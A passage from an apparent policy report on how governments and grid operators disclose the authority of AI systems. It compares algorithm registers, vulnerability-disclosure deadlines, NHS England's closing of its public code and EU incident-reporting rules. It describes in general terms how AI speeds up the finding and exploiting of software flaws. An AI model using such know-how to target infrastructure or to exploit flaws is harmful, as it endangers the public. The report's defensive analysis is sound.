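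The guidance gives the example of an imaginary council that uses an algorithm to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. The admissions team checks the allocation and a director approves it before families hear the result. The entry states that "human officers can override the recommendation". The council also counts the decisions that staff override, and this count is one of the fourteen facts listed for the invented grid operator.

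The template has no separate field for how long a person has to intervene or how the service would run if the tool failed. This information matters little for school places, which the council allocates once a year, but it would matter a great deal for a system that disconnects customers within seconds.

The guidance warns that some technical details could help an attacker and recommends leaving out those that pose an unnecessary risk. But it also calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence" and argues that if publishing the facts in the template would endanger a tool, the tool very probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway. Kerckhoffs's principle leads to a similar test for an authority level.

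### Which systems the British rule leaves out

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) makes publishing records compulsory only for certain organisations and certain tools. It covers central government departments and those of their agencies that deal with the public. It excludes organisations outside the Freedom of Information Act, including most privately owned utilities. Local police forces and fire services may publish records but do not have to.

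The tool must either deal directly with the public or significantly influence a decision that affects them. The policy targets specific operational decisions about "individuals, organisations or groups". It covers, for example, a tool that scores a person, an object or a location during a customs check. Predictive analysis for the "future energy grid", road and rail usage, and flood risk would normally be out of scope because these are "not decisions about individuals".

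That is reasonable for a long-term forecast, since predicting higher demand in ten years does not cut off anyone's power. But an AI that chooses which districts to disconnect would seem to pass the tool test, because it makes an operational decision about groups of people. Even the Swiss autopilot might pass, because it decides which companies' offers the grid buys, and the policy counts an economic effect on organisations.

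The duty would not apply to the hypothetical operator because of the kind of organisation it is, whatever its AI does. A government that wanted public records of AI in grid control could therefore keep the British definition of a tool largely unchanged, and would mainly have to extend the rule to private infrastructure companies.

### Withholding one field at a time

A British department decides what to leave out of a published record by imagining that someone has made a freedom-of-information request for the complete version. It publishes the text it would release and removes or generalises only the text it would black out. It withholds the whole record only if it would refuse to confirm that the tool exists, which the UK government expects to be rare.

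The policy includes an example entry for a defence tool. The department withholds the purposes of the tool's datasets because they might help someone evade the tool. It writes "EXEMPT" and the reason in that field, and publishes the rest of the record. In 2020, by contrast, FERC made entire notices of penalty secret.

Nobody outside the department reviews an exemption when the department publishes the record. But if the record marks the omission, a reader can see which fact is missing and request it under freedom of information law. If the department refuses, the Information Commissioner can examine the refusal.

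The American rules treat individual entries similarly but exclude much more AI from the inventory. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires federal agencies to list their AI "use cases" every year. An agency that cannot release some details must still publish the others, and it may not hide an entry to avoid embarrassment. But the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish an inventory, and other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system.

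The American guidance also lets an agency report some common uses together, including AI that manages or carries out cybersecurity controls. A tool that sorts security warnings and one that cuts computers off the network without approval could therefore appear on the same line. An agency must list such a tool separately only if it counts as "high-impact".

Canada has not settled which AI systems its register will exclude for security reasons. Its first register left out AI inside low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa accepts that the government may need to omit tools for national security or for defence against cyberattacks, but she thinks predictive policing and face recognition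 should be included.

### What American and Canadian entries reveal

The table compares the standard fields in three of the registers with facts that matter for decision authority.

| Fact | UK | United States | Canada, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority level | Free text on how the tool fits into the decision and what people review | Free text on the system's outputs | General description only |
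| Accountable person | Job title of the senior responsible owner | Contact email address, which may be a general one | Department or agency only |
| Override | Free text, with human decisions and review | A multiple-choice question on a "fail-safe", for deployed high-impact uses | No field |
| Fallback | No separate field | Possibly covered by the fail-safe question | No field |
| Appeal | Free text | A multiple-choice question, for deployed high-impact uses | No field |
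| How often staff use it | Free text | No field | No field |

The American fail-safe question is whether the system has an appropriate fail-safe "that minimizes the risk of significant harm". An agency can answer yes if it has an automatic cut-off, an engineer with a stop button, or a supervisor who reviews decisions the next day, so readers cannot tell from the answer who can stop the system or how quickly.

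Agencies often leave risk information out of the federal AI inventory. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside count of the 2025 data, found that agencies reported a working fail-safe for 37 of 445 high-impact uses and one in progress for 81. They marked the question as not applicable for 10 and left it blank for 317. The total appears to include systems not yet deployed, for which agencies do not have to answer, so the blanks overstate how often agencies broke the rule. The Brookings Institution's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) looked only at deployed systems and found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses lacked some required risk information.

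The narrower definition of "high-impact" AI is another problem. Under the previous administration, agencies had to give extra information about AI that could "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. Since 2025, they have had to do so only if the AI is the "principal basis" for the outcome. An agency can argue that a system that only advises is never the principal basis, because a person makes the decision. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the riskier category between 2024 and 2025, including tools for sorting threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of them, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis.

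Advisory systems can still do harm, as the mistaken gun alert near Baltimore showed. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, says in the news site FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. She suggests asking whether the AI is part of the decision process at all. That test would cover advisory systems again, and a separate field for the authority level could distinguish them from systems that act alone.

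Canada's first register has the least information about human control. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) coded all 409 entries for what they conveyed about the algorithm, the organisation around it and the judgement of its staff. They found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries described technical abilities and efficiency, but mostly obscured the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to run the systems. The researchers call the result "visibility without contestability".

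Their study covers the register's text, not how staff use the systems, so it can't show whether human control was missing in practice. The government also presented this version as an early draft for consultation. Scassa suggested that the register also state whether a human oversees each system and at what point. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the government planned to publish a second version by the end of 2026 and reported in June that a draft was on schedule.

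### Infrastructure and police entries

Health care counts as critical infrastructure, and the Dutch health inspectorate has published a clear entry for one of its tools in the Algorithm Register. In two sentences, machine-translated into English, the entry explains that a decision tree "helps prioritise new healthcare providers" and that the result prompts the inspectorate to make a request. A patient might next ask how often the tool gave a dangerous provider a low priority.

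Scassa notes that the Dutch register also contains 13 entries on policing, including face recognition and predictive policing. The European Union plans to keep police systems in a closed section of its own database. The Dutch entries show that a government can list such systems publicly, but they do not prove that publication is harmless.

Several British records concern weather, transport and energy. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) mentions one for the supercomputer that produces the national weather forecast and one for a tool that picks which vehicle-testing garages inspectors should visit. Another record describes how the energy department automatically issues rebates on energy bills, without requiring people to apply. A British-style record of BOSCO, the Spanish program for a similar discount,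 would not have contained the code, but an honest one would have had to explain that electricity companies must follow the program's result.

AI Analytics counts 131 entries under energy and environment in the American inventory, 285 under law enforcement and 53 under cybersecurity. Agencies gave no details for 24 entries across the whole inventory. They have probably withheld more uses than that, because an agency may remove an entry from the public version entirely if the law allows it.

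None of these registers requires a private grid company to describe its control room. Most of the power grid AI systems described earlier would be missing from them even if every public body complied fully.

### Counts and completeness

The registers have grown quickly, as these totals show.

| Register | Entries | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 125 | Spring 2026 |
| Netherlands | 1,450 | June 2026 |
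| United States | 3,611 | 2025 inventory |
| Canada | 409 | November 2025 |

The totals are a poor guide to which government is most open. The American and Canadian totals include systems still in development, while a British body only has to publish a record once it is piloting or using a tool. The American inventory also includes internal research that the British rule would not cover.

Growth in the number of entries can mislead in the same way. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in one year, but the agency told FedScoop that it had begun to report research projects and that its use of AI had not changed much. Estimates of the whole American inventory's growth in 2025 also differ. FedScoop puts the increase at nearly 70%, while Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts it at 105% because it starts from a lower total for 2024.

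A better measure is the share of eligible systems that appear in the register, but this requires knowing how many eligible systems exist. The British government promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every eligible tool that its departments had identified by that March. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, reports that the government kept this promise. The target excluded the agencies attached to those departments. It also relied on each department to identify its own tools, so any tool a department overlooked would be missing from both the register and the target.

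Dutch public bodies have been slow to fill their algorithm register. It opened with 109 entries in December 2022 and had 291 in February 2024. Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* (2024) called that only a fraction of the risky algorithms in government use. By June 2026, the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 513 participating organisations. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, while Maastricht had joined but published none. A resident of Maastricht can't tell from the register whether the city has no relevant algorithms or has not listed them.

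Australia requires most government agencies to publish a statement on how they use AI, rather than a list of individual systems. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decisions, found that the statements were often hard to locate and varied greatly in quality. The researchers found no statement for 30 public bodies that the policy might have covered, though the agency in charge of the policy considered them out of scope.

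### When disclosure changes behaviour

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared a range of American disclosure laws. They argue that publishing facts changes an organisation's behaviour only if people use the information in decisions they already make, and the organisation then notices that they are acting differently and has a reason to respond. If either step fails, the organisation can comply fully with the law without changing what it does.

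Restaurant hygiene grades are one of their successful examples. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a letter grade from their latest inspection. Customers see the grade at the door while choosing where to eat, and a restaurant with a C loses business until its next inspection.

An algorithm register lacks most of these advantages. Households do not consult it before using electricity, and they could not switch to a different grid if they disliked what they read. Publication alone therefore gives the invented operator little reason to change its AI. Pressure would have to come from readers with some power over the operator, such as regulators or courts, or from readers who can influence them, such as journalists.

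Low readership does not prove that a register has failed. A city auditor who reads one entry and discovers that a system lacks an override may achieve more than 10,000 residents who glance at the home page. But the entry must contain something definite for the auditor to check.

### What expert readers have achieved

Experts read these registers. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, used the federal inventories to study how agencies use generative AI. FedScoop reporters and Brookings researchers compared the inventories from year to year. In Australia, ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a project that saves each version of the agencies' statements and highlights changes, because the official list keeps no history.

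These readers have been good at finding gaps. The Office of Management and Budget received the American entries before the public did and could have asked agencies to complete them, but Brookings found that most deployed high-impact uses still lacked required information. Of the evidence from the four countries, this is the clearest sign that publicity can add to private oversight, because it let outsiders see that a central authority had accepted incomplete answers. Friedler noticed that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published less about its safeguards in 2025 than a year earlier. She told FedScoop that this made her much less confident in the care the department was taking.

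Experts have also found entries too vague to use. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* quotes Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who found it "extremely difficult" to learn from the Justice Department's inventory how good the department's AI tools were or who oversaw them.

Members of the Dutch parliament put forward several motions because they were worried about slow progress on the half-empty register. In 2025 the government reported that ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year. The Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management promised to publish all its "impactful" algorithms, a broader category, by 2026. This exchange fits the pattern Bovens describes, in which a forum questions an official body and obtains a response. But the response was a promise of more entries, and there is no sign that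 it changed what any algorithm was allowed to do.

American agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. Around then, they revised many entries in their AI inventories. According to FedScoop, several agencies added detail, and some removed the high-impact label. The timing suggests that the deadline prompted these changes, and a regulator could set such a deadline without publishing anything. But publication let reporters see which agencies had removed the label instead of describing their safeguards.

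An Australian case is equally hard to interpret. In October 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner replaced a statement that it used no AI with a list of uses, named the officials responsible, and publicly promised that AI would not make statutory or administrative decisions, according to APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*. The tracker, which uses an AI model to summarise changes, shows when the text changed, but not whether the office changed it because a reader had complained or simply because it had started using AI.

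Such cases support a modest version of the argument that a few expert readers are enough. These readers can detect missing, vague or altered entries, and sometimes get a government to promise better ones. The evidence that their reading makes an AI system safer or fairer is much weaker. The outsiders who uncovered serious problems in New Orleans and in the BOSCO case used leaks, interviews, legal requests and design documents.

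It is also difficult to know how much of the information in a register is new. Canada assembled the first version of its register partly from answers to access-to-information requests and parliamentary questions, according to the Government of Canada. The register made that information easier to find, but it is not fully responsible for any changes that information had already led to.

### A study that would compare publicity with private review

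In May 2025, the Government Digital Service named assessing the impact of British records as a task for the following year. A useful first step would be for researchers to list every tool that a public body had changed, restricted or withdrawn, then establish what prompted each decision. If staff acted because a journalist or lawyer quoted the register, the documents should show it. Page views would be a poor substitute because they do not distinguish auditors from casual visitors.

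Tracing cannot show what would have happened without the register, however. For that, a government could run an experiment while extending its register to new bodies, such as police forces, water companies or smaller municipalities. All of them would complete the same form, including the authority level, the override and the fallback. The government would then assign them at random to one of three groups:

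- a regulator receives the entries in confidence and must review them
- the regulator reviews the entries and the government also publishes them
- the government publishes the entries and also sends them to journalists, auditors and local campaigners.

The regulator would have the same duties in all three groups. After two years, inspectors who did not know which group a body belonged to would check whether each system stayed within its stated authority, whether staff could use the override in practice, and how many faults the body had corrected. If the second group did no better than the first, publication alone would have added little. If only the third group improved, registers would need active readers, which a government could provide by paying auditors or notifying local newspapers of new entries.

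Suppose bodies correct a serious fault in 10% of systems under confidential review, and publication raises this to 20%. The experiment would need about 200 systems in each group to detect this difference reliably, and more if several belong to the same body, because one careful manager may improve them all. Britain's 125 records would be too few, but the Dutch register added more than 400 descriptions between July 2025 and June 2026.

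The researchers should also record any attacks and attempts to game the systems. Serious attacks are so rare that finding none among a few hundred systems would prove little, but a clear rise in attempted intrusions at the bodies with published entries would be a good reason to stop.

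## When to publish: vulnerability disclosure and faster AI-assisted attacks

Computer security specialists have argued for decades about when to publish vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker misuse a system. If the finder publishes a flaw immediately, attackers may use it before anyone can repair it, but the supplier has little reason to hurry and customers cannot protect themselves if it stays secret indefinitely.

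### From private report to publication

The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide written with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, explains how suppliers should handle these reports:

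1. The finder reports the flaw through a channel that the supplier has advertised, and the supplier replies within a few working days.
2. They agree how long to keep the flaw private, starting from the period in the supplier's published policy.
3. The supplier confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a fix, which the finder can test.
4. The supplier releases the fix with a public notice of the affected versions, the cause and the remedy.

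The agencies advise against fixing flaws without disclosing them, because customers are less likely to install an update if they don't know what it repairs. But for software developed for government use, they recommend disclosing flaws privately.

Deadlines matter most when a supplier is slow. The table compares the disclosure rules of three organisations: CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University (*Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*); Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products (2019); and Dragos, an industrial security company (*Legal & Privacy*).

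| Organisation | Usual time from report to publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, whether or not a fix exists | Sooner if attackers are using the flaw; later if the fix requires changes to a standard or the core of an operating system |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, or 30 days after the fix if the supplier meets the deadline | Up to 14 extra days if a fix is imminent; a 7-day deadline if attackers are using the flaw |
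| Dragos | 90 days | Can move to publication if the supplier has not responded after 28 days |

Google's researchers adopted deadlines after more than a decade of letting suppliers choose the publication date. Many fixes had taken over six months, and some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, suppliers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within Google Project Zero's 90-day deadline and another 238 during the 14-day extension. The remaining 60 became public without a fix. One supplier's response time improved by 40% over seven years. But Google had no comparison group, and software companies had other reasons to take security more seriously, so the deadlines may not explain all of the improvement.

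### Why industrial equipment often gets longer

A power station may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install an update that a phone could install overnight. Engineers also have to check that the update doesn't disturb the physical process, since a controller that restarts at the wrong moment can do as much damage as an attacker. A disclosure deadline that gives the supplier enough time to write a fix may therefore be too short for operators to install it.

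The extra time is usually negotiated. Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, has the same 90-day deadline as Google Project Zero. Project Zero applies its normal policy to hardware, though it accepts that old designs can make a quick fix very difficult. It has made exceptions, such as waiting 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors.

CERT/CC can also warn critical infrastructure sites before the public if it believes they are at risk. Operators that can't install a fix can then take other precautions. A water company, for example, could disconnect a vulnerable pump controller from the internet until the next shutdown. But early warnings make a leak more likely, and CISA and its partners caution that keeping a flaw secret for a long time does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find it independently.

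### Announcing a flaw without describing it

In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial of announcing flaws much earlier. Willis (2025), a member of the team, explained that a fix often has to pass through several companies. A chip maker may fix its software promptly, but phone owners stay exposed until phone makers include the fix in their own updates. With an early announcement, those companies know that a fix is coming, and outsiders can see how long it takes.

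Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publishes the supplier's name, the affected product, the report date and the deadline. It withholds technical details, sample attack code and anything else it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw. Willis called the announcement "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". He accepted that it could bring unwelcome attention to suppliers that have no other companies to warn.

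The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of announcements, showed 57 closed reports from that year. Half of them had taken 42 days or less to close. Another 44 reports were still within their deadlines and 6 were overdue. Five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Android or Pixel products.

The list has been less useful for tracking when a fix reaches users, which was one of the trial's purposes. For 46 of the 57 closed reports, the team did not know when the first user's device was protected. The list also doesn't record attacks, so it can't show whether the announcements helped anyone exploit a flaw.

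The trial does show that an organisation can announce a security problem before publishing its details. An auditor of the invented grid operator could similarly announce that it had found a fault in the disconnection system and that the operator had until 30 June to repair it, then publish the cause afterwards. This would be riskier than Google's announcements, though. Attackers already assume that phones contain undiscovered flaws, so they learn little from hearing that one more exists. A notice about one grid operator could single it out as a target, as FERC feared when it withheld violators' names. The auditor might therefore announce only the number of unrepaired faults across the industry until the deadline passes.

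### Early studies of fixes and attacks

Researchers tried to measure both effects of disclosure long before AI could find flaws. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compared how quickly suppliers released patches, or fixes, before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure made a supplier nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a supplier had a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any one day, for example, it would take about 69 days to reach an even chance of having released one. At 2.5%, it would take about 27 days.

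Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied attacks on decoy computers. When a supplier patched a flaw that had not been public, attacks on it rose sharply and then declined. The patch revealed the flaw to attackers before many owners had installed it.

*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2011) analysed security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. When finders disclosed a flaw immediately, attacks spread sooner and reached slightly more of the vulnerable systems, but the total number of attacks was slightly lower.

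None of these studies randomly assigned flaws to early or late disclosure. A finder may publish immediately because attackers already know about a flaw, in which case the attacks would have come early anyway. The attackers in these studies also had to read patches and write their own attack code.

### How AI has shortened the time available

Attackers were getting faster before AI could do much of this work. The security company Mandiant (2024) reported in *How Low Can You Go?* that the average time from a patch to the flaw's exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023.

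By 2026, AI could do some of the slowest steps in minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* reports that the security researcher Himanshu Anand used AI to turn a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working attack in 30 minutes. The supplier had already released a patch, but an organisation that installs updates once a month would have been exposed for weeks.

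AI also makes it more likely that several people will find the same flaw. Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop get expensive goods for free, and learned that ten other researchers had reported it over the previous six weeks. Attackers can probably find a flaw that so many researchers have found.

Faster discovery of flaws weakens the case for long private periods. Suppose outsiders have a 1% chance of finding a given flaw in any week. Their chance of finding it within 13 weeks, about the length of a 90-day deadline, is 12%. If AI raises the weekly chance to 10%, the 13-week chance rises to 75%, and keeping the flaw private may protect nobody for most of the supplier's 90 days.

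Suppliers cannot always respond by fixing flaws faster. Disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic let selected organisations use its Mythos model to look for flaws. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, who had patched 75. Many of the others may still have been within their deadlines, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. AI can also help defenders. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released 423 security fixes in April 2026.

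Governments have begun to shorten their own deadlines for fixing software flaws. *Policy Pulse* reports that a CISA directive now gives US federal agencies as little as three days to fix the most critical flaws that attackers are exploiting.

Anand's attack and the Glasswing totals show what AI can do, but not how soon real attackers act after a disclosure. To measure AI's effect on that delay, researchers would need dates for each disclosure, patch and first attack, and some evidence that the attacker had used AI. Such evidence is hard to obtain because attack code doesn't usually show whether its author used AI.

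### NHS England makes its code private

In spring 2026 the possibility of AI-assisted attacks led NHS England, which runs the health service in England, to withdraw information it had already published. It had put much of its software on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The NHS service standard requires teams to make new source code open, apart from sensitive information such as secret keys.

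According to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*, staff then received an order to make every code repository "private by default" from 11 May. A repository holds a project's code and the history of its changes. Teams had until 6 May to request an exemption, which required an exceptional need and approval from the organisation's Engineering Board.

NHS England reasoned that public repositories reveal design decisions and configuration details as well as code, and that AI models can now analyse all of this in bulk. The order named Mythos as one such model. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary and meant to strengthen security while the organisation assessed the new models, and promised to keep publishing code where there was a clear need.

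There was some evidence of real danger. *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest article by Sal Kimmich and Simon John for the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, says the closures followed reports, made through Project Glasswing, of flaws in NHS England's systems. Managers who had just learned that an AI model had found flaws in their organisation's software could reasonably want time to check the rest before attackers did.

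But AI may not have been the only reason. NHS England had removed its open-source policy from its website in December 2025, before the order. It called this a routine clean-up, but a source told Digital Health News (*NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages*) that the organisation had security concerns and doubted it could maintain open-source software.

Outside experts disagreed about the order. Saif Abed, who runs a cybersecurity consultancy, called it "a sensible temporary step" but expected NHS England to publish an assessment of the threat and a funded plan to deal with it. Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at the NHS technology unit NHSX, urged people to complain to their members of parliament. A petition against the closures gathered more than 2,000 signatures.

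### The Government Digital Service's reply

On 14 May, three days after the order took effect, the Government Digital Service and the science and technology department published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* (2026), guidance for the whole public sector. It does not name NHS England, but it addresses the same argument and recommends keeping code open by default.

The paper accepts that published code can make an attacker's work faster and less uncertain, and that AI may increase this advantage, but it considers the advantage usually small compared with the effect of leaving a flaw unrepaired. Attackers can also test a running service without seeing its code, and AI helps them do that too. Once code has been public, other people may hold copies, so making it private can give managers a false sense of security. It can also remove outside readers who might have reported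 a flaw.

A team that wants to keep some code closed should write a short threat model describing who the attacker is, what they would learn from the code, and how this could realistically lead to harm. The exception should be narrow, and someone should reapprove it periodically. For example, if the software looks for fraudulent prescriptions, the attacker could be someone who sells medicines illegally. The code would reveal how many prescriptions trigger a check, and the seller would stay just below that number. This would justify hiding the number, but not the code that prints the prescriptions.

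Like the Spanish court's ruling on BOSCO, the guidance requires a specific danger to justify withholding code, not one that applies to all code. Before publication, it also requires every system to have a named owner, a way for outsiders to report flaws, and a timetable for repairing serious ones. Teams must keep passwords out of their repositories, and remove security thresholds and the addresses of administrators' log-in pages if publishing them would make an attack much easier. If a team can't meet these conditions, the Government Digital Service wants it to repair or retire the system rather than hide its code.

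Eden welcomed the guidance as a public rebuke to NHS England. In *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (2026), he suggested that if NHS England did not change course, the Government Digital Service (GDS) should perhaps have the power to veto such decisions. GDS could not simply overrule this decision. OpenSSF's guest authors say that GDS standards are enforced inconsistently and that NHS England has considerable independence.

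### What happened to the NHS code

Estimates of the number of repositories closed by 17 May range from nearly 200 to more than 850. Volunteers had already copied the code, so the closures did not remove it from circulation. *The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)* (List, 2026) describes a public archive of code that British government bodies have withdrawn. List found mostly website code, data analysis and miscellaneous items, not state secrets.

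NHS England has not reversed its policy. Näder's *Public code does not stay public by itself* (2026) reported on 23 November that about a third of the repositories belonging to four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from public view since May, including at least 152 since the start of September. Näder works for FSFE, which opposes such closures. The missing material includes software for vaccinations and screening, but also documentation and the code that produces health statistics.

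Other parts of government have continued to publish code. In September the housing ministry released the code for a system that manages data on Ukrainian refugees' accommodation. Stevens (2026) explained in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source* that other public bodies could reuse it, but accepted that some code may need to stay private for security reasons.

A flaw in the old code remains in the service until someone repairs it, although NHS England could fairly argue that the archived copies will become less useful as its programmers write new code. The breadth of the closures is harder to defend. A short threat model might justify hiding parts of a vaccination system, but it is hard to imagine a convincing one for most statistical code. The dispute is still about what might happen, because neither side has pointed to an attack that began with NHS England's public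 code.

### Whether AI makes secrecy more valuable

Until recently, a large codebase had some protection because few attackers would bother to read all of it. AI can read it in hours, which gives owners a new reason to keep code private. But AI also makes flaws in private code easier to find from outside. In Swire's model, secrecy loses value when attackers can make many attempts and learn from each one, and AI helps attackers do both.

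Whether secrecy does more good than harm depends on how the owner uses the extra time. If a team closes its code for six weeks, searches it with the AI tools attackers use and repairs the flaws it finds, this may prevent an attack. But if nobody repairs the flaws, an attacker who doesn't need the code can still exploit them. Secrecy is more useful for an old industrial controller that its owner can't patch for years, provided the code has never been public and attackers can't buy the same controller and examine it.

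Facts about an AI system's authority differ from software vulnerabilities. The statement that the invented operator's AI may disconnect a tenth of customers without approval contains no programming error for an attacker's AI to find. Attackers could use AI to collect such statements from thousands of operators and look for the most attractive target, but a person could compare a few dozen grid companies in an afternoon without AI. AI also makes the same facts easier to infer from news reports, job advertisements and records of past power cuts, so an operator gains less by hiding them.

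As attackers improve, it becomes more important to limit what a deceived or compromised system may do, so customers and regulators have more reason to know the limit. Exact thresholds are more like code, because an attacker's AI could use them directly to plan a disturbance.

An operator that must add an independent check before it can safely publish its AI's authority level could follow the method of coordinated disclosure. It would tell the regulator immediately, agree to add a second measurement within 90 days, and publish the authority level at that deadline. Unlike most software suppliers, the operator would have a simple way to make the flaw harmless before the deadline if the work were late. It could have its conventional relays handle sudden shortages again until the work was finished.

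### Reporting incidents in the European Union

After an incident, the public knows that something went wrong but usually not what caused it. Two European Union laws require companies to report certain incidents to the authorities. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected equipment, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as *Policy Pulse* notes. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems.

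| | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The manufacturer of the product | The provider of the AI system |
| What they must report | Flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the product's security | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights |
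| Who receives the report | A national cyber incident team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through one platform | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened |
| Deadline | An early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report follows within 14 days of a remedy for a flaw, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident | 15 days at most, 10 for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |
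| What becomes public | The manufacturer must inform affected users. Authorities may inform the public about a severe incident if this would help prevent or limit harm | Article 73 does not require publication |

The Cyber Resilience Act separates reporting that a flaw exists from reporting its details, as Google does. The 24-hour warning can be brief, and the technical explanation comes later. Authorities can also delay passing a report to their counterparts in other countries for good security reasons. Once a remedy exists, ENISA can add the flaw to a public European database if the manufacturer agrees.

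Neither law guarantees that the invented operator's customers would learn about a mistake by its AI. Suppose the system misreads an instrument and cuts power to 100,000 homes for an hour. The Cyber Resilience Act would probably not apply, because no attacker exploited a flaw and the product's security was not affected. Under the AI Act, the two-day deadline applies only if the disruption is "serious and irreversible", and the operator could argue that the outage was reversible because it restored power. If a patient with medical equipment at home suffered serious harm, the provider would have up to 15 days to report, or 10 if the patient died.

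The supplier would file the report, unless the operator had built the system itself. An operator that only uses the system must tell the supplier and the authorities about a serious incident. If the supplier already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Suppliers of AI for power grids will have little to report under Article 73 until the postponed high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

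A regulator that wanted the public to hear sooner could require two notices. In the first, within a day or two of the power cut, the operator would say how many customers lost power, whether the AI acted alone and whether an engineer intervened. Customers would already know most of this, so an attacker would gain little from it. The second notice would explain the cause, leaving out any sensor locations and exact thresholds. The operator would publish it after repairing the fault or on a fixed date, whichever came first.

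## Ranking disclosures by accountability value and risk

An operator that splits an incident report into a public notice and a later explanation has to decide which facts go in each. It faces the same choice for everything else it could disclose about an AI system. Officials have made similar choices about maps and energy data for roughly twenty years, usually by answering a few yes-or-no questions.

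### Published methods

In the United States, the Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) follow much the same steps RAND recommended for public maps. An agency may restrict data only if it would help an attacker, is hard to find elsewhere, and poses a security risk that outweighs its benefit to society. Before restricting data, the agency should consider removing or blurring the sensitive part. The National Academies' *Geospatial Data Governance Policies and Procedures* (2025), a guide for airports, suggests a similar process.

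The committee worries about very specific and timely information, so it is more concerned about a daily inventory of hazardous materials than a yearly average. It does not consider a facility's existence or general layout sensitive. It also warns that security advisers may overestimate the risk of disclosure and are unlikely to know all the other sources of the same information. The benefits of disclosure are easier to overlook because they are spread among many users.

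Britain's energy regulator requires network companies to presume that their data is open. Under Ofgem's *Data Best Practice Supporting Information* (2026), a company that finds a risk should look for the smallest change that removes it. In one example, a company wants to publish the spare capacity at each substation. Live figures could help someone plan an attack, so the security rating is amber. Delaying the figures by 24 hours changes the rating to green. The company must record its reasons and give outsiders a contact for challenging the decision.

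Ofgem has since become more cautious. *Securing Open Data in Energy* (2026), a consultation it published in May, cites attackers' use of AI and the sabotage in Berlin that January, which left 40,000 households without power for more than four days. Ofgem wants to keep the presumption of openness but expects companies to restrict more data to known partners. Under the two more centralised of its three proposals, the public would usually still see a description of any dataset that a company withheld.

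These methods produce a yes, a no or a colour rating. In National Grid's *Data Sharing Assessment* (2024), a completed form for one dataset, every rating is green. That is enough to justify releasing the dataset, but colours can't show which of fourteen facts to publish first when each carries a little risk.

### Calculating a score

A ranking needs two numbers for each fact. The first is its accountability value, *V*:

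*V* = (*A* + *C*) × *N*

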